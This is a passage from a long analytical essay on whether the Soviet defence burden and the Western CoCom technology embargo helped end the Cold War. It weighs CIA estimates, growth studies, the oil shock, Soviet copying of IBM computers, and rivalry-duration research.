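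*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) puts the burden in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 percent of output, "at least four times the U.S. level". The lower figure is the CIA's, and the upper is based on the share of the workforce employed in the defence sector. The range is reasonable, but the multiple looks too high. A secret CIA assessment with figures to 1983 put the Soviet share at about 14 percent and the American share at 7. In March 1986, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported a joint CIA and DIA estimate of 15 to 17 percent, against 6.7 percent for the United States. By these estimates, the Soviet burden was two to three times the American one. Even with a Soviet share of 20 percent, a ratio of four would require an American share of 5 percent.

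A Soviet defence burden two to three times the American one is still heavy, and it follows from the size of the two economies. The secret assessment estimated that Soviet military programmes cost $235 billion in 1983, about 15 percent more than American outlays, and the CIA thought the Soviet economy was only a little over half as large as the American one. A country with an economy that much smaller than its rival's has to spend roughly double the share of its output to keep level. This part of the case for a cost-imposing strategy is sound.

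The size of the Soviet economy is itself disputed. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complained that American experts had thought it about three times as large as it turned out to be. If output was smaller than the CIA believed, the same military spending was a larger burden. An estimate of 15 percent of output, for example, becomes 20 percent if the economy was a quarter smaller. Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* concedes that the CIA's figures were probably too high but finds quite weak evidence for an error as large as Moynihan claimed. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* quotes Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky, who argued that the CIA reported slower growth and falling productivity but that its numbers "did not convey any sense of crisis".

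### A flat line and a rising one

In a 1994 essay in *The Atlantic*, Lebow and Stein wrote that Soviet defence spending "remained more or less constant throughout the 1980s". The blog One Salient Oversight (2012) quotes the line to dispute the idea that Reagan ruined the Soviet Union by outspending it. But Brooks and Wohlforth reproduce a series, taken from a history of the CIA estimates by Noel Firth and James Noren, in which the defence share climbs through the early and mid-1980s. Yet Noren himself, in his account of the agency's work, wrote that the share varied only between 14 and 16 percent from 1960 to 1990.

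The two series differ mainly because of prices. Noren's flat series values military and civilian output at 1982 prices in every year, while the rising one uses each year's own prices. Suppose a hypothetical economy produces 100 units, 15 of them military, and all output grows by 10 percent in volume. At constant prices, the burden stays at 15 percent. If weapons prices also rise by 20 percent and all other prices by 5 percent, the burden at current prices rises to nearly 17 percent.

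The current-price series is the better guide to exhaustion because it comes closer to what the country gave up each year to arm itself. The constant-price series is a better measure of how much military power the money bought. But this distinction depends on a judgement about why weapons became more expensive. If a new fighter cost twice as much as the old one because it was twice as good, the extra cost was real growth. Lee and Rosefielde accused the CIA of counting too much of this growth as inflation.

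Describing the burden as "constant" also leaves out considerable changes within the period. Weapons purchases were flat from about 1975 to 1984, but spending on operations, maintenance and research kept rising, so the total grew by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the economy. Growth sped up for three years after Gorbachev took power, with a spurt in spending on aircraft and missiles, and then spending fell sharply. A comparison of the start and end of the decade therefore shows little change in the burden, while one that stops in 1987 shows a rise.

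The plateau in Soviet arms purchases counts against the claim that American pressure drove Soviet spending up. The American buildup began in the late 1970s, but Soviet purchases did not increase over the next several years. In 1982 the CIA predicted that Soviet spending would keep growing at its historical rate or faster, because Moscow might perceive an accelerating arms competition. A year later the agency announced that purchases had been flat since 1976. CIA leaders and Pentagon officials strongly resisted this finding, which came as Reagan's buildup was gathering speed. Robert Gates suggested in 1985 that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have thought the threat manageable and their existing purchases sufficient.

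In the RAND study *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, Becker (1981) had already doubted that outside threats explained the long Soviet buildup and traced it to the leadership's own priorities. On this evidence, most of the burden Gorbachev complained about predated Reagan. The spurt of 1985–87 is the best candidate for a response to American pressure, though Noren leaves open how far it was one. The projects Moscow approved in July 1985 in answer to SDI can explain little of it because they contained little new money.

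### What the burden cost in growth

William Easterly and Stanley Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) is the best-known attempt to measure whether arms spending held the economy back. It compared Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 with that of other countries, adjusting for each country's investment and the education and skills of its people. After these adjustments, Soviet growth was the worst in the world, and it got worse over time. The Soviet Union had invested like a country on its way to becoming rich, but without the growth to match.

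To test the role of defence, they used an equation that the economist Landau had fitted to cross-country data. In it, growth rises with military spending at low levels of spending and falls with it at high levels, and Soviet spending was very high. They found "some evidence" that the defence burden "modestly contributed" to the decline. An earlier version of the paper called the evidence "tentative", and Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, calls the military spending result not very significant.

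A second part of the study looked for the main cause in Soviet data for 1950 to 1987. Soviet planners had raised output chiefly by adding machines and factories faster than workers, but Japan and South Korea had done this too and prospered. Easterly and Fischer concluded that the Soviet Union was unusually bad at putting machines in place of people. Economists measure this ability with the elasticity of substitution, written σ in the standard equation:

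output = A × [a × K^(−r) + (1 − a) × L^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = 1/σ − 1

Here K is capital, L is labour, A is overall efficiency and a is the weight of capital. With equal weights and the same workforce, doubling the machines raises output by 41 percent at σ = 1, and each later doubling adds another 41 percent. At 0.37, which Saul gives as the study's original estimate, the first doubling adds only 28 percent. No number of machines can then raise output by much more than 50 percent in total, so the economy slows down even if nobody makes new mistakes.

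In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Brendan Beare (2008) identifies a simple error in this part of the work and reports that correcting it changes the results substantially. The original equation let the rate of technical progress differ by decade but, as Saul explains, it did so in a way that made efficiency jump at the boundaries between decades. If efficiency improves by 3 percent a year for ten years and then by 2 percent, it should keep rising from the level it had reached. An equation that applies the new rate to all eleven years shows a total gain of 30 percent in the tenth year and 22 percent in the eleventh, a drop that never happened. The other estimates have to shift to fit real data around these false jumps.

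Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism as valid and helpful but said that a modified model still pointed to a low elasticity. The explanation for the slowdown is therefore open to doubt. The error was in the equation for Soviet history, however, and does not affect the comparison across countries. The findings that the Soviet record was dismal and that defence had a modest, uncertain effect still hold.

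The argument over elasticity nevertheless matters for the defence burden. At constant prices the burden hardly moved after 1960, while growth fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s. A steady burden does not by itself explain why growth kept slowing, but Harrison describes one way it might do so. If machines were a poor substitute for workers, the Soviet Union had to invest an ever larger share of its output to keep growing, and a fixed military share would have held back growth more each year. This explanation is much weaker if the elasticity was not low.

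A simple sum gives a sense of scale. Suppose Moscow had cut its defence burden by three points, from 15 percent of output to 12, and invested the difference at a return of 10 percent a year:

extra growth = 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3 points a year

After ten years, output would have been about 3 percent higher. That is a useful gain, but it adds only about 0.3 points to annual growth, a tenth of the slowdown of about three points. By the same arithmetic, halving the defence burden to the American level would have added about 0.8 points, though the return on investment was very unlikely to stay at 10 percent with so much extra investment.

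Even for the smaller cut, 10 percent is generous. Greenslade wrote that the return on Soviet investment had become very low and that a large transfer from arms to investment would produce a disproportionately small rise in growth. Planners could easily send soldiers to farms, as Khrushchev did in the 1950s, but they found it much harder to convert a missile plant to make other goods well. Harrison adds that in standard growth theory the faster growth is temporary. Once the stock of factories has adjusted to the higher rate of investment, growth returns to its old pace, with output at a higher level.

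The calculation leaves out scientists and engineers. Greenslade cited an estimate that the military took about three-quarters of all Soviet research and development, and Allen, in *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy*, blames the slowdown on disastrous investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military. This diversion is the strongest argument that arms ruined growth, because new technology has effects that a 10 percent return does not capture. However, according to a passage quoted on the blog Nintil, Easterly and Fischer showed that civilian research spending rose substantially between 1959 and 1984. Greenslade also doubted that civilian industry could have used many more researchers without deep reform. Its factories ignored most of the inventions they could already have adopted.

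### Decline and the cost of empire

Brooks and Wohlforth focus more on what Soviet leaders could do about the slowdown than on what caused it. They argue that relative decline pushed the leadership towards retrenchment and largely produced the new ideas of Gorbachev's circle.

In the decade before 1985 the American economy grew on average one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, even on CIA figures that probably flattered Moscow. Brooks and Wohlforth compare this with Britain before the First World War. Between 1893 and 1913 Britain trailed Germany by an average of 0.8 points a year, and the gap caused something close to panic among British politicians and led to a major change in foreign policy. (The totals they also give, growth of 56 percent for Britain and 90 percent for Germany, imply a gap nearer one point.)

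They think the same gap hurt Moscow more. Britain had several rivals and could hope they would check one another, but the Soviet Union had only one, so whatever it lost the United States gained. Britain was also defending a lead, while the Soviet Union had never produced more than 57 percent of American output and based its claim to be an equal on the expectation that it would catch up.

Slower growth also made the existing defence burden harder to bear. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, 15 of them military, and the armed forces want 4.5 percent more each year, roughly the increase the CIA had wrongly thought the Soviet military was getting. They need an extra 0.7 units. That is about a seventh of the new output if the economy grows by 5 percent, but a third if it grows by 2 percent, which leaves much less for everyone else.

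The empire was also becoming more expensive. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union's international position cost it more than twice as much in 1982 as in 1970, and the Central Committee put foreign aid alone at 2 percent of output. The Soviet Union sent Eastern Europe fuel and raw materials that were getting more expensive to extract, and received goods that it often could not have sold on the world market. In 1980 and 1981, the Politburo ruled out sending troops to Poland because it judged that the country could not afford to. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, Moscow also lent heavily to keep its allies solvent.

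A declining power can respond by hardening its position. Russia had traditionally done so by squeezing consumers to pay for a technological leap, and senior officers wanted to do this again in the early 1980s. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, this approach had become unattractive because Western firms were spreading production across borders and sharing the cost of research. By one count, companies in information technology and biotechnology formed an average of 27 new alliances a year in 1976–79 and 271 a year in 1984–87. The Soviet bloc took part in almost none of this, so self-reliance meant competing alone with the pooled research of all the rich economies when the bloc had least to spare.

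The best support for the argument that the Soviet defence burden was too heavy comes from people who disliked reform. Conservative officials such as Yegor Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov also wanted to cut the cost of empire, and retired Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War uniformly described military spending as more than the economy could bear. These men had no wish to flatter Gorbachev, although officers who lost an empire may prefer to blame the economy.

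The timing partly fits Brooks and Wohlforth's argument. Gorbachev at first kept a large increase in military spending in the 1986–90 plan, escalated the war in Afghanistan and hoped that faster growth would pay for everything. Brooks and Wohlforth date his radical steps to 1988, after that hope had failed, and that December he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. But he had already offered to halve strategic weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, when the budget deficit was still only 2.4 percent of output. Economic pressure explains the troop cuts and the looser control of Eastern Europe better than it explains the nuclear offers.

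Informed forecasts from the time are also evidence against the idea that economic conditions determined Soviet policy. Becker expected Brezhnev's successors to muddle through. In July 1984 the CIA, which had estimated both the defence burden and the slowdown, judged it unlikely that economic trouble would produce a leadership with significantly different foreign policy aims by 1990. Gorbachev took office eight months later. The same economic conditions were compatible with several more years of decline under leaders who changed nothing.

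### Reform, oil and grain

Vladimir Kontorovich, an émigré economist, argues in *The Economic Fallacy* (1993) that the Soviet economy was not failing when Gorbachev inherited it. In his account, it grew slowly and wasted a great deal, but it could have carried on if reform had not broken it.

Figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth show that Soviet output grew by between 1.3 and 2.1 percent a year from 1987 to 1989, much as it had before Gorbachev, and then fell by 12 percent in 1990 and 13 percent in 1991. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 11 percent in 1989. These figures fit fairly well with the view of Noren, whose agency had followed the slowdown for twenty-five years. He thinks the system might have been doomed at some point, but that bad luck and bad policy brought its end forward. An anti-alcohol campaign reduced state revenue and left shoppers with even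 less to buy. Partial reforms freed factories from central orders before there were markets to guide them. The sudden switch towards consumer goods disrupted machine building and left the energy industry short of investment.

Brooks and Wohlforth could accept nearly all of this and reply that Gorbachev took such risks because of decline. Kontorovich's case leaves room for pressure as a distant cause but not a direct one, because a leader who had chosen to live with slow growth might have sustained the defence burden and preserved the state.

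In *The Soviet Collapse*, Yegor Gaidar (2007), Russia's acting prime minister in the early 1990s, focuses on grain and oil. Soviet grain production stagnated between 1966 and 1990 while 80 million people moved from farms to cities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New insights on the Soviet Union's collapse*. The state covered the shortfall by buying grain abroad with money from oil and gas, and later with loans. Gorbachev told a party meeting that the country was buying grain "because we cannot survive without it".

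This made the food supply dependent on the price of oil. On 13 September 1985 Saudi Arabia, no longer willing to hold back production to support prices, decided to win back its share of the market. Oil fell from about $25 a barrel to less than $10 within months, and a column carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists puts the Soviet loss at $20 billion a year. Soviet wells produced more in 1987 than in 1985, so the loss came from lower prices rather than lower output.

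Gaidar's account explains the timing of the crisis better than the defence burden does, because the oil shock was sudden and the burden was old. But it does not fully explain the delay between the shock and the crisis. The Soviet Union still had a small hard-currency surplus in 1986, and its deficit did not reach crisis level until 1990, when it totalled $11.8 billion in six months. Borrowing postponed the crisis, and reform made it worse by cutting investment in energy.

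According to City Journal's summary of his book, Gaidar thinks heavy military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse by preventing productive investment in a centralised economy that could not adapt and depended completely on the world price of oil. But he rejects the idea that Reagan's arms race brought the regime down. The oil price was a severe form of outside pressure, but in this account the Saudis applied it to win back customers.

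### Slow growth, retrenchment and collapse

Harrison examines a model by Murray Wolfson that expresses the exhaustion story as an inequality. In the model, a state must invest enough to replace worn-out capital, provide enough consumption to keep its people loyal and working, and maintain enough military force to deter attack.

minimum investment + minimum consumption + minimum deterrence ≤ total output

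American military spending determines how much the Soviet Union needs to spend on defence. If the American economy grows faster than the Soviet one and its military spending grows with it, the investment, consumption and defence that the Soviet Union needs will eventually exceed its output. Then its capital decays, its population defects or the country is left undefended.

In practice these minimums are flexible. German arms production tripled between 1941 and 1944 under heavy bombing, while Germany also expanded its industry. Soviet citizens had already endured much worse conditions than they faced in 1985. The military minimum was partly a matter of opinion, as Gorbachev showed when he decided that his country needed less force than his generals had told him. Harrison's main objection is that the economy began to collapse in 1990 even though Gorbachev had relaxed the military constraint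 in the late 1980s to make room for investment and consumption.

A defence burden that slows growth can last for decades. The Soviet Union spent around 15 percent of its output on arms under Khrushchev, Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, and each of them found this tolerable. Such a burden leads to a change of policy only when leaders believe that the money has a better use and that redirecting it is safe. Gorbachev believed both by 1988, after slow growth had spoiled his first plan and relations with Washington had improved. American arms spending contributed to the first belief but could not have produced the second.

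An excessive military budget is not enough to bring down a state, because the government can cut it, as the Soviet government did. But the Soviet state also lost the ability to collect and spend money. Its partial reforms had weakened the ministries and the party that used to run the economy, and in 1991 the republics refused to pay into the union budget. By the end of that year the ruble was losing its use as money, and factories and workers were turning to barter.

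## What the Western technology embargo did to Soviet computing

Moscow could cut its defence budget by decree, but it could not close the gap in electronics that way. The United States and its allies had spent almost forty years trying to keep advanced computing equipment out of Soviet hands, which makes their embargo the closest precedent for today's chip controls. Soviet computing fell far behind, but it is harder to establish how much of the lag the embargo caused, because the Soviet economy often made poor use of the Western technology it obtained.

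### How CoCom worked

In 1949 the United States passed an Export Control Act and founded CoCom with its allies. CoCom's members, eventually seventeen, included Japan and most of NATO. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" without the force of a treaty. It operated largely out of public view because European governments did not want to discriminate openly against Soviet trade. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that no member should sell to the Soviet bloc. The lists covered computers, software, telecommunications, metalworking machinery, power equipment and, in the early years, typewriters.

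Each government enforced the CoCom lists through its own export licences, and American restrictions went well beyond them. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on export controls and Soviet computing, reports that in 1968 the American lists included 1,300 categories that CoCom did not restrict, and that Eastern Europe could readily buy 1,100 of them from America's allies.

A government could ask CoCom for an exception if a listed item had lost its military importance or was unlikely to serve a military purpose. The other members then reviewed the request, and the United States sometimes took many months to reply. Approval often came with conditions. The seller might have to limit the computer's capacity, collect reports on how the buyer used its processor time, or station staff at the site to train and watch the operators. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested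 thousands of exceptions a year. One American exception allowed Bryant Grinder to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviets improve their missile guidance.

In 1976 a Pentagon task force argued in the Bucy Report that the West should have been controlling "design and manufacturing know-how" more tightly than finished products, because a country that learned to manufacture computers could make thousands of its own. The Pentagon followed with a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, and Washington pressed its allies to adopt similar controls.

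The new approach made it harder to tell civilian goods from military ones, because the same know-how serves both. The task force even wanted to control computers in ordinary commercial use, arguing that they would raise the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington asked its partners to restrict personal computers. Mastanduno explains in *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, that the concern was that someone might link enough of them to approach the power of a supercomputer. The allies replied that anyone could buy a personal computer on a street corner.

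Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history: the list of controlled goods tends to grow, a determined target obtains many of them anyway, and enforcement causes disputes among allies. The list grew partly because some technology had both civilian and military uses. Presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet conduct that had nothing to do with technology, and members of Congress attacked officials who had approved a sale that later proved embarrassing.

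The allies' worst quarrel came after Poland's government imposed martial law in 1981. Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said a friend had "deeply wounded" Britain, and European governments told their firms to ignore the American rules and honour their contracts.

### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union was one of the few countries that had built working electronic digital computers by the early 1950s, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, and Cappiello thinks it presented a real challenge to Western computing later in the decade. But Soviet industry struggled to mass-produce computers, and in 1966 planners decided they needed a family of compatible machines.

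IBM's System/360, introduced in 1964, was a range of mainframes of different sizes that could run the same software. Mikhail Sulim, deputy minister of the radio industry, had been negotiating with two other Western firms, Siemens of West Germany and ICL of Britain. The Council of Ministers preferred the IBM design, although IBM was unwilling to cooperate. On 30 December 1967 the party and the government approved Resolution 1180/420, which provided for imports of Western technology and diverted effort from domestic research. The historian Anne Fitzpatrick calls this the "make-or-take" decision.

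Sergei Lebedev, one of the founders of Soviet computing, opposed importing foreign technology. The military considered foreign models a security risk and a disgrace, and kept its own computing projects. Sulim resigned in 1970, partly because he thought the 360 was already obsolete. He later said, "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one."

Cappiello argues that Western export policy helped push Moscow down that path. By 1967 IBM had sold computers from an earlier series to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Soviet planners expected access to keep improving and hoped their allies could buy technology that the West would not sell to Moscow. In her account, the gradual loosening of the embargo caused much of the damage, because it made Soviet research look like a waste of money and left the country dependent on what its adversaries would release.

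The dates fit this account only loosely. Holland (1974), in the RAND journal *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, wrote that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to copy the 360 almost exactly ten years earlier. The official history put the decision in December 1969, when six Soviet-bloc countries signed an agreement to build the computers together. If the leak was accurate, Moscow decided to copy IBM before most of the sales Cappiello emphasises, and IBM's commercial success probably mattered more than changes in licensing.

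The Soviet bloc called the result the Unified System (ES), or Ryad ("series"). *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes it as effectively a reverse-engineered IBM System/360. Copying saved the Soviets much of the cost of design and most of the cost of writing software. But a CIA memorandum from the 1970s, *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, described the project as "in serious trouble" and at least three years late. The first Ryad computers reached users seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied, and the second generation, modelled on IBM's System/370, was just as late. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, argues that copying condemned the Soviet Union to backwardness, because the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers finished a copy.

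### What the Soviets bought, stole and smuggled

Some Western computers reached the Soviet Union legally. Time reported that in 1975 the airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac machines for about $5 million each to handle international reservations. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) notes that the Commerce Department denied fewer than 5 percent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union in 1978. That figure makes the embargo look looser than it was, since companies had little reason to apply for licences they expected Washington to refuse.

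Spies obtained much of the rest. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were doing so, some 60 of them at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. John McMahon, deputy director of the CIA, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, openly or by spying. American and West German firms also helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory.

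Soviet customers competed with one another for these machines. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Galeev and Sastry use Soviet archives to show that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for the same model.

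In the most notorious sale, in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom clearly prohibited. Norway's trade ministry recorded its part of the shipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as an older model that was not on CoCom's list. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site between 1982 and 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, and American intelligence analysts discovered the new designs in 1987.

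Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French firms were supplying similar machines. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well". Each violation thus made the next easier to justify. The United States had overlooked most earlier evasions, but this time it imposed sanctions on both suppliers. Galeev and Sastry attribute the severity of this response partly to American fears of Japanese competition.

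### How far behind the Soviets were

Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and the figure may describe the whole lead rather than the part the controls added. A few years later the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

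The Pentagon made another estimate from the Farewell documents, which a former engineer in Directorate T had supplied. It calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The mid-1970s estimate is hard to reconcile with Mountain's figure, unless the two measured different things. If theft and smuggling did cut the lead by about six years, a much tighter embargo might have delayed the Soviets considerably longer than the actual one did.

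The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) has the most detailed comparison. It measures the American lead by the dates when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products:

- three to five years in memory chips;
- four to six years in microprocessors and minicomputers;
- seven to eight years in mainframes;
- about ten years in magnetic disk systems.

Comparing dates of first delivery understates the Soviet lag because it ignores how many machines Soviet factories made and how well those machines worked. To account for this, the CIA added about four years to the estimated lag in mainframes for ordinary users. Companies in the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output also slowed improvement, because large production runs help manufacturers quickly find the steps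 that spoil chips.

In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made 8,668,000, about 170 times as many, according to Brooks and Wohlforth. The Soviet five-year plan called for 1.1 million computers by the end of 1990, but one Western analyst quoted by Tech Monitor thought the country needed about 28 million. The embargo cannot easily explain a gap this large. Soviet factories had been making microprocessors, including copies of American ones, for about a decade, but they could not make good ones in the millions and had no mass market to sell them to.

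Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. He claimed only a delay in the military field, and the evidence supports that claim better than any specific estimate of the delay in years.

### The embargo or the planned economy

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it was bad at absorption, which means putting acquired technology to work, spreading it from one factory to others and improving on it. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment put those quotas at risk. Factories had few direct links with one another, so an advance at one plant rarely spread. Western firms, by contrast, risked losing customers to rivals if they didn't improve their products.

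In 1985 the CIA also blamed the lag on the Soviet system. Its list of reasons included rigid planning, secrecy between institutes, the separation of designers from factories, and officials' fear that computers would weaken their control of information. Export controls were not on the list. But the agency thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time, so it saw some value in controls on manufacturing know-how.

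Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". The strongest argument for their view is that the Soviet Union never caught up in computing, despite enormous efforts to obtain Western machines. Scarcity also made Soviet planning worse, since ministries wasted money bidding against each other for goods they could otherwise have ordered from a catalogue. But the essay also describes wasteful allocation as the critical Soviet problem and concludes that CoCom's results were mixed at best. Mastanduno thinks that controls can contribute modestly to a lead and are worth having if the list of controlled goods stays short. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the Soviet lag to credit to CoCom.

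One way to separate the embargo's effects from those of central planning is to compare periods of looser and tighter controls, as Levin and colleagues do. Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the technology gap persisted throughout. This suggests that the controls were not the main cause of the gap, though the test is rough because the West still withheld its best equipment during the looser years and American technology was improving quickly.

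Industries in which the Soviets could buy what they wanted provide a better test. Hanson found that Soviet chemical plants still depended on Western suppliers after importing a large amount of Western equipment. In one case, the managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the valve should be turned three times counterclockwise with both hands.

A Japanese firm built the Soviets a complete computer-memory factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, and handed it over in December 1976. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5 percent of capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. The factory was also nearly obsolete when it opened, because the Japanese firm stopped making that kind of memory the same year.

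The embargo's main target was the Soviet armed forces, but the CIA believed that high-priority military projects had enough computers and that shortages mainly affected other users. This suggests that Soviet priorities caused the difference, although the armed forces also had first claim on much of what Soviet spies brought home.

The Toshiba case, however, is evidence that denying technology could matter. A high-priority shipyard received a few excellent machines and foreign technicians to keep the software current, and it made quieter propellers. The Soviet system could absorb foreign technology when it concentrated on one task and the suppliers stayed to help. Keeping those machines out of Leningrad would probably have delayed quieter submarines, no matter how badly the rest of the economy used computers.

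Historians could settle more of this by finding out, for each controlled technology, when Soviet engineers first obtained it and when Soviet industry first produced or used it in quantity. KGB files and export licences could supply the first date, and factory records the second. A long wait before acquisition followed by quick use would suggest that the embargo caused the delay, while early acquisition followed by years of low output, as happened at Yerevan, would suggest that the planned economy did.

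Even then, the two causes could not be separated completely. Cappiello quotes the economist David Dyker, who argues that earlier Soviet planners could acquire technology by buying licences and manuals or taking machines apart. By the 1970s and 1980s, he says, much of the important knowledge passed directly between people who worked closely together. Soviet secrecy and Western controls both restricted that kind of contact, so the embargo probably did more harm than it would have done to an open economy. On balance, the embargo seems to have delayed some military electronics by a few years, while the planned economy accounts for most of the lag and nearly all of the difference in output.

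### Whether the lag made Moscow want to settle

The Soviet generals first reacted to the technology gap by hardening their position. In the early 1980s they wanted a crash programme in microelectronics on the scale of the 1950s drive to build hydrogen bombs and missiles, but this time the economy was growing too slowly to pay for it easily.

Gorbachev also began by trying to catch up. He gave priority to microelectronics, computers, telecommunications and automated machine tools, according to the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987). He expected ideas from the defence industry to improve civilian factories and hoped to draw more on Eastern European partners. By 1987 it was clear that neither would be enough. That year the government legalised foreign investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it let foreigners own majority stakes in joint ventures.

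The embargo gave Soviet leaders a reason to improve relations with the West as well as to open the economy. Brooks and Wohlforth find that these leaders clearly understood the West would relax its restrictions only if they adopted a milder foreign policy. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used the prospect of Western technology and capital to win over sceptics. At the Washington summit of December 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, told George Shultz that his country wanted to join the modern world. He linked this to the INF Treaty, which he called lopsided, and said, "We cannot continue to be isolated." The quotation comes from Shultz's memoirs. Akhromeyev had an obvious reason to flatter his hosts, but he was no liberal reformer and gained little by calling his own side's treaty lopsided.

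This is the best evidence that the embargo helped to end the rivalry, but Moscow itself caused much of the isolation that worried Akhromeyev. Soviet law had kept foreign investors out for about sixty years, and secrecy cut Soviet scientists off even from each other. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's conservative chief of staff, complained that "we stewed in our own juices" because most electronics went to a closed defence sector. As Western companies formed more research alliances, that isolation also became more damaging, even where the embargo had not changed.

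Western technology controls had been in place since 1949, and for most of that time Soviet leaders responded by spying, copying and building up their forces. The controls became a reason to settle only after domestic remedies had failed and a leader was willing to soften foreign policy in exchange for access to Western technology. Even then, Moscow began unilateral force cuts without firm guarantees that it would get that technology.

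## How other rivalries responded to pressure and denial

Soviet leaders withstood Western pressure for almost forty years and then changed course within about five. One case cannot show which response is more typical. Political scientists have compared dozens of rivalries and found that domestic trouble matters a good deal in ending them. Their data are less useful for judging whether a rival can create that trouble on purpose, or what happens when one state cuts another off from a particular technology. The best evidence on those questions comes from individual cases.

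### When rivalries end

Scholars disagree on how many rivalries there have been, with lists ranging from 34 to 290 (Cox 2010, *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*). Some scholars call two states rivals if they have had a minimum number of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, within a set period. Others look at whether the states' leaders saw each other as threats. The United States and Haiti are rivals by the first method, because American troops occupied Haiti, but not by the second. In one comparison of six lists, only 23 rivalries appeared in all of them.

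The political scientist D. Scott Bennett compiled two of those lists. In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) he tested several explanations together on 63 rivalries. He estimated the hazard of ending, which is the chance that a rivalry ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His model, known as a Weibull model, lets the hazard change with age:

hazard after t years = λ × p × t^(p−1)

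Here λ sets the general level of the hazard, which varies with conditions such as a change of regime, and p sets the effect of the rivalry's age. If p is 1, an old rivalry is no more likely to end than a young one. If p were 2, for example, the hazard at forty years would be four times the hazard at ten.

Bennett found that rivalries become much more likely to end as they age. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes. His results for political shocks and security concerns depended on how he defined them.

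A rivalry's age makes it hard to judge whether pressure helped end it. The Cold War was about forty years old when it began to wind down, so a president who pressed hard in the 1980s was more likely to see it end than one who pressed equally hard in the 1950s, even if the pressure did nothing. The US-China rivalry is a less promising case because it is probably younger. Michael Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, writes in *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry* (Engelsberg Ideas) that great-power rivalries since 1816 lasted about 60 years on average, and that only three lasted a century. The American rivalry with China is 77 years old if it began in 1949, but only 16 if it began around 2010, when it intensified. The later date seems more sensible, since the two countries cooperated against Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s.

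Mazarr also cites a RAND study that found seven ways in which great-power rivalries gave way to better relations:

- conquest and occupation;
- defeat in a major war without occupation;
- political upheaval;
- the break-up of a state;
- acceptance of a lesser status;
- a turn towards a more pressing threat;
- a decision that easing off served the national interest better.

Economic exhaustion is not on the list, though it could lie behind an upheaval or the acceptance of a lesser status.

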